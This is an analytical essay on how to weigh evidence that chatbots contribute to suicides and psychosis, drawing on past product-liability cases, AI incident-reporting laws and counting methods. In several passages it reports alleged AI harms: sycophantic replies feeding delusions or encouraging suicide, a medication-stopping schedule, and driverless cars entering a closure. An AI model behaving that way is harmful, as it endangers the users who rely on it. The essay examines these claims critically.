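| ChatGPT and suicide | About 23,500 a year among American users | 33 lawsuits, not all over suicides |

For DES and asbestos, there were far more cases than expected. The same was true of the silica claims, but most of those diagnoses were unreliable, so the comparison is useful only if someone independent has confirmed the cases. The suicides are easier to confirm than the silicosis was, since they don't depend on a hired doctor's diagnosis. But, as with Bendectin, far more cases could occur by coincidence than lawyers have found, so the number they have found is almost no evidence either way. A product can also increase a common harm, as DES did with infertility.

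AI psychosis does slightly better on this test if we look only at people who were unlikely to become psychotic anyway. Relapses among people with schizophrenia are common with or without chatbots. A first psychosis in a healthy 50-year-old who has taken no drugs is much rarer, so a modest number of well-documented cases could be informative. Doctors who treated the patients should confirm these cases, as at Vanderbilt. If law firms began screening chatbot users for AI psychosis, the silica ruling would be a reason to check how many doctors had made the diagnoses and whether the patients' own doctors agreed.

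The second difference is that only Herbst had a comparison group. Wakefield had 12 patients and Herbst had eight, but Herbst could show that the suspected cause was unusual among similar people who were well. No one has yet made this kind of comparison for the chatbot suicides or AI psychosis.

Eight patients would be too few for a study of chatbots, because so many people use them. Suppose researchers found that seven of eight people who died by suicide had used ChatGPT every week. If 48% of Americans use it that often, chance would produce a result at least that extreme about 3% of the time, far more than one in 2.3 million. A narrower exposure, such as receiving a reply that encouraged suicide, would be more informative because it is probably rare among users.

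The true alarms also involved a more specific mechanism. A floor mat that traps a pedal leaves evidence that inspectors can check. DES caused visible changes in vaginal tissue. These changes are a sign of a higher and earlier dose, and women who had them had higher risks of most of the harms. By contrast, plaintiffs blamed Bendectin for defects of the limbs, heart, mouth and genitals, which did not form the kind of recognisable pattern that drugs such as thalidomide produce.

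Claims that chatbots contributed to suicides are fairly easy to assess, because a log can show the exact reply that supposedly did the damage. AI psychosis is harder to assess, since the label covers relapses, new delusions and strange ideas that fall short of illness. The proposed mechanism, a chatbot that keeps agreeing with a false belief, is clear enough to test, but a plausible mechanism isn't sufficient evidence. Wakefield also proposed one, in which the vaccine damaged the gut and the gut then affected the brain. Toyota's critics had a specific theory too, which data from the cars' recorders often contradicted. A theory about chatbots should make a prediction that could prove false, such as more breakdowns among users of the most sycophantic models.

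### Why these episodes give no success rate

Four of these alarms failed (Bendectin, implants, MMR and silica), two held up (DES and asbestos), and Toyota's was half right. These are the episodes that people still write about, so we can't infer from them that lawsuits are right about a third of the time. Alarms tend to become famous if the harm was terrible or the mistake was expensive. Most people have never heard of the suits that lawyers dropped, or the ones that led to a new line on a warning label. Adding Vioxx and tobacco would make the record look better, but we would be choosing them because they are famous too.

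The DES and asbestos alarms also began with doctors, before the mass litigation. Both show that a handful of cases can point to a real danger, but both are weak evidence about alarms that lawyers start.

To calculate a success rate, researchers would need a list of cases chosen without regard to how they ended. They could reasonably start with the 115 large groups of federal product suits that Reuters examined for its investigation of court secrecy. They would then have to find the best later study of each product, and many of the products may not have one.

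## Which records and methods would correct the picture

Old lawsuits can show how often past alarms were right. Correcting the picture of AI requires recording harms as they happen, including those that wouldn't interest a newspaper or a lawyer. A few laws now require AI companies to report harms to a government, but these laws leave out most of the harms described so far, and the public will see very little of what companies report.

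### What the law makes companies report

Article 55, one of two reporting duties in the European Union's AI Act, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The duty began in August 2025, with the Commission's power to enforce it starting a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A serious incident is one in which AI directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. Companies that sign the Act's voluntary code have 2 to 15 days to report, depending on severity, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government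 Notifications* (2025).

Article 73 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to tell national regulators about a serious incident within 15 days, or 10 if someone died. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples of such systems, including software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. Article 73 took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, but a week earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) had postponed the rules that define high-risk systems. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, Article 73 appears to apply to no systems. Most systems already on sale by those dates will stay exempt unless their design changes significantly.

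California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office. These include any single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. They also include injuries that result from the theft of a model or from a developer losing control of one. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 2027.

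California's companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, is closer to the subject of the lawsuits. It covers chatbots that can sustain a human-like relationship with a user. As passed in 2025, it requires their operators to report every year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to a crisis service.

| Law | Who reports | What counts | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents, including a single death | No duty to publish reports |
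| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, in practice from December 2027 | Serious incidents, including a single death | No duty to publish reports |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Catastrophes, harmful thefts of models, harmful loss of control | An anonymised annual summary, from 2027 |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots, from July 2027 | Referrals to crisis services | The state posts the data online |
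| New York RAISE Act | Large developers, from 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | No duty to publish reports |

Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026.

### Why the news remains the main source

The Tumbler Ridge shooting killed or wounded 35 people, too few to meet California's threshold for a catastrophe even if everyone agreed that ChatGPT was to blame. A single suicide falls even further below it.

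The companion-chatbot law will produce a public count of referrals, but the count will be hard to interpret. If an operator reports 10,000 referrals, its chatbot may have caught nearly everyone in crisis or missed most of them. If the figure doubles the next year, more users may be suicidal, or the software may have become better at detecting them. The law doesn't require operators to report how many suicidal users got no referral, or what happened to those who got one.

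European law comes closer to covering the chatbot cases. If a French teenager died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI might well have to report the death to the AI Office. But the company would first have to accept that its model could have contributed, and in Adam Raine's case it has told a court that ChatGPT did not cause his death. The Commission has tried to make reporting easier by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Even if OpenAI filed a report, it could stay in the AI Office's files, and the public would probably first hear of the death from a journalist or a lawyer.

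Some of the official reports will also start out as news. Under the code, signatories are meant to look for incidents in media reports and incident databases, as the Future of Life Institute notes. This is sensible, since a company may have no other way to learn that a user has died, but the AI Office's records will partly reflect which incidents the news covers.

### Driverless cars, where rates are possible

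The records on driverless cars are much better. Since 2021 the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report a crash if it was serious enough (for example, an airbag opened or someone went to hospital) and the automated driving system was on within 30 seconds of it. Companies must report these crashes whether or not they think their software was at fault, whereas the duty under Article 73 depends on the provider finding or suspecting a causal link.

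Mengesha and colleagues divided the reported crashes by estimates of the miles driven:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes with injury or property damage | 537 | 1,021 |
| Driverless miles | 57 million | 187 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | 5.4 |

Someone who saw only the first row would conclude that the cars were becoming more dangerous, though the rate fell by about two-fifths.

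The mileage is less reliable than the crash count, because it comes from an industry association and from milestones that Waymo, the largest operator, has announced. To get the 2025 total, the researchers scaled up Waymo's miles using the average of two estimates of its share, 49% and 68%. The 68% figure is Waymo's share of crash reports, so using it as a share of miles assumes that Waymo crashes as often per mile as its rivals. Using only the 49% estimate, the 2025 rate would be about 4.4 crashes per million miles, and using only the 68% estimate, it would be about 7.5. The rate falls either way, by between a fifth and a half.

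By February 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 200 million miles without a human driver, according to a company announcement that Mengesha and colleagues cite. Waymo's own safety analyses have found far fewer injury crashes than expected for human drivers over the same distance. The news in November 2026 gave a very different impression. California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. The company has also had to recall its software several times.

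Waymo's low injury rate is compatible with the bad news about its cars. Waymo says that nobody was hurt in the freeway incidents, so they don't count toward an injury rate, although a car that drives into a construction zone could easily kill someone. Readers need the news coverage to learn about that failure and the injury rate to learn how rarely the cars injure people.

Waymo wrote the analyses, however, and chose which human drivers to compare itself with. Outsiders can check its crashes against NHTSA's reports but depend on the company for the mileage. The results also show little about deaths. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so we would expect only two or three in 200 million miles, too few for a reliable comparison.

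Chatbot companies file no equivalent reports, and a rule requiring them would be harder to write because a car's sensors record a crash, while OpenAI may not find out that a user has died until the family sues.

### Estimating harm and exposure separately

The crash rates come from a method that Mengesha and colleagues also applied to chatbots and self-harm. They word the question precisely and estimate harm and exposure separately. For each estimate, they prefer an official count. If there isn't one, they combine partial sources, and if there are too few of those, they ask experts for a range. If the top of the range is more than 100 times the bottom, they give no estimate.

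Giving no estimate can be the right answer, as wrongful arrests after face recognition show. Researchers tried to estimate how many people American state and local police wrongly arrest each year because the software misidentified them. The American Civil Liberties Union had documented two cases a year from 2022 to 2024, while a search of the AI Incident Database suggested six in 2022 and between 15 and 71 in 2024. Seven federal agencies had run about 60,000 searches by April 2023, but nobody systematically counts the searches by state and local police, who run most of them. The researchers therefore declined to say whether the harm was rising or falling. A state could obtain the missing count by making its police log every search.

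How much we can trust the answer depends on the records. In the researchers' simulations, exposure rose and the rate of harm fell in 91% of runs for driverless cars, compared with 59% for their estimate of chatbots and self-harm. They allowed for an error of only about 10% in the crash counts, and a much larger one in the self-harm figures.

As with fraud complaints, a trend is reliable only if the share of harms that gets recorded stays steady, and a wave of lawsuits between the two years would change that share. The method can also miss a short spike. OpenAI withdrew its overly sycophantic April 2025 update within days, and any harm it did would be hard to find in an annual figure.

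### Asking every patient about AI

Clinics could learn a lot by asking every patient about chatbots. Suppose a hospital admits 500 people with psychosis in a year, and the notes mention a chatbot in ten cases, all of which involved harm from the chatbot. Staff then start asking everyone, and find that 200 of the next 500 patients use a chatbot most days. In 25 of those 200 cases, the conversations had fed a delusion.

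The notes made it look as if chatbots harm every psychotic patient who uses them. Based on the answers, chatbots harmed one in eight frequent users, and the notes seem to have missed more than half of the harmful cases. To find out whether 40% is an unusually high rate of chatbot use, the hospital could ask appendicitis patients of similar ages the same questions.

The questions should be the same for every patient and shouldn't hint that the chatbot is to blame. They could cover which product the patient used, how often, and whether heavy use began before or after the first symptoms. Some patients will forget or hide their use, and the method will miss people who never seek care. Coroners could ask about chatbots in every suicide case, rather than only when a relative brings them up.

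### Giving researchers access to usage data

Companies hold the best records of exposure, but they have a fair reason not to hand over millions of private conversations. Researchers can analyze this data without reading it if an independent body runs their analysis on the company's servers and releases only the totals. That body can also add a small random error to each total so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data.

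This protection barely affects large counts. If the random error is usually under ten, a count of 2,000 dangerous replies is still accurate to within about half a percent, but the same error would make a count of four suicides in a small state useless. Privacy-protected totals are therefore much better for measuring how often chatbots fail than for measuring rare outcomes.

To study deaths, researchers would need to link chatbot accounts to death records. Medical researchers already use the National Death Index, a federal file of American deaths, to find out which of their participants have died. A trusted third party could do the matching and return only a comparison, such as the death rates of suicidal users who got safe replies and those who got dangerous ones. The matching would be imperfect because some accounts have no real name attached, and it would need users' consent or a clear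 legal basis.

### Estimating unseen cases from two lists

Capture-recapture estimates how many cases are missing from every list. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch 40 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. If 12 of the next 30 fish they catch have marks, they can estimate the total:

*estimated total = (first catch × second catch) ÷ number in both = (40 × 30) ÷ 12 = 100*

The second catch of 30 fish included 12 of the 40 marked fish, or 30%. If it also included 30% of all the fish in the lake, the lake holds 100.

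The same arithmetic works for people. Suppose a city's hospitals list 40 people whose delusions grew worse with chatbot use, a helpline lists 30, and 12 people are on both lists. The estimated total is 100 people (40 × 30 ÷ 12). The two lists together contain 58 (40 + 30 − 12), so an estimated 42 are on neither. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from about 65 to 130.

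The method works only if being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other, which isn't true of lists compiled from news stories. Suppose that only 50 of the 100 cases reached the news, and that two databases draw only on news stories. The first contains 40 of the 50, or 80%. The second contains 30, and about 80% of those, or 24, are also in the first. The formula then gives (40 × 30) ÷ 24 = 50, which is the number of cases in the news rather than the total. Together the databases contain 46 different cases, so they would seem to lack only four when they actually lack 54.

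| | List A | List B | On both | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent lists | 40 | 30 | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Both lists rely on the news | 40 | 30 | 24 | 50 | 100 |
| Independent lists, four matches overlooked | 40 | 30 | 8 | 150 | 100 |

Real AI databases resemble the second row. Mengesha and colleagues think that the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor draw on largely the same sources. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) found that 25 of the 657 incidents in the AI Incident Database in May 2024 had come from AIAAIC, a rival catalogue. The AI Incident Database's reports came most often from large news outlets, led by *The Guardian*. One of the two main databases held six individual American self-harm cases from 2025, and the other held three. If all three were among the six, the formula would put the national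 total at six.

Errors in matching can instead make the estimate too high, as in the last row. Matching is hard when lists define a case differently. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as one incident per family. If two databases made different choices, a computer would find few matches between them and the estimate would be far too high.

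Better lists would come from people who don't rely on the news, such as clinicians, coroners and insurers. Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool their policyholders' incidents in a shared database, and the American government to run a voluntary, anonymous reporting scheme like the one NASA runs for aviation. Such lists could still overlap too much, because a severe case is more likely to appear on all of them. A third list and separate estimates for severe and mild cases would each help researchers detect part of this problem.

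### How to read a single new case

Most readers will only ever have one alarming story, rather than two independent lists. An example is the lawsuit over the woman with epilepsy whose parents say ChatGPT designed a schedule for stopping her medication. Four steps help keep such a story in proportion.

1. **Check the source and the event.** This story comes from a complaint, which is one side's account. Check too whether the event is new, since another lawsuit over the Tumbler Ridge shooting would add a plaintiff but no new shooting.
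2. **Decide what the case proves.** If a complete chat log contains the schedule, it proves that this version of ChatGPT could produce one. The log can't prove that she would have kept taking the drug without it.
3. **Turn what it suggests into a test.** Other patients may have received similar advice. Researchers could ask current models about stopping the same drug several hundred times, in long conversations as well as short ones. That would also test OpenAI's reply that its newer models handle emergencies better.
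4. **Name the missing figure.** To judge how common the failure is, we need to know how many people ask a chatbot about stopping a vital medicine and what share of them get a dangerous answer. To judge whether such answers cause deaths, we need to know how often similar patients stop their medication after a safe answer, or without asking a chatbot at all.
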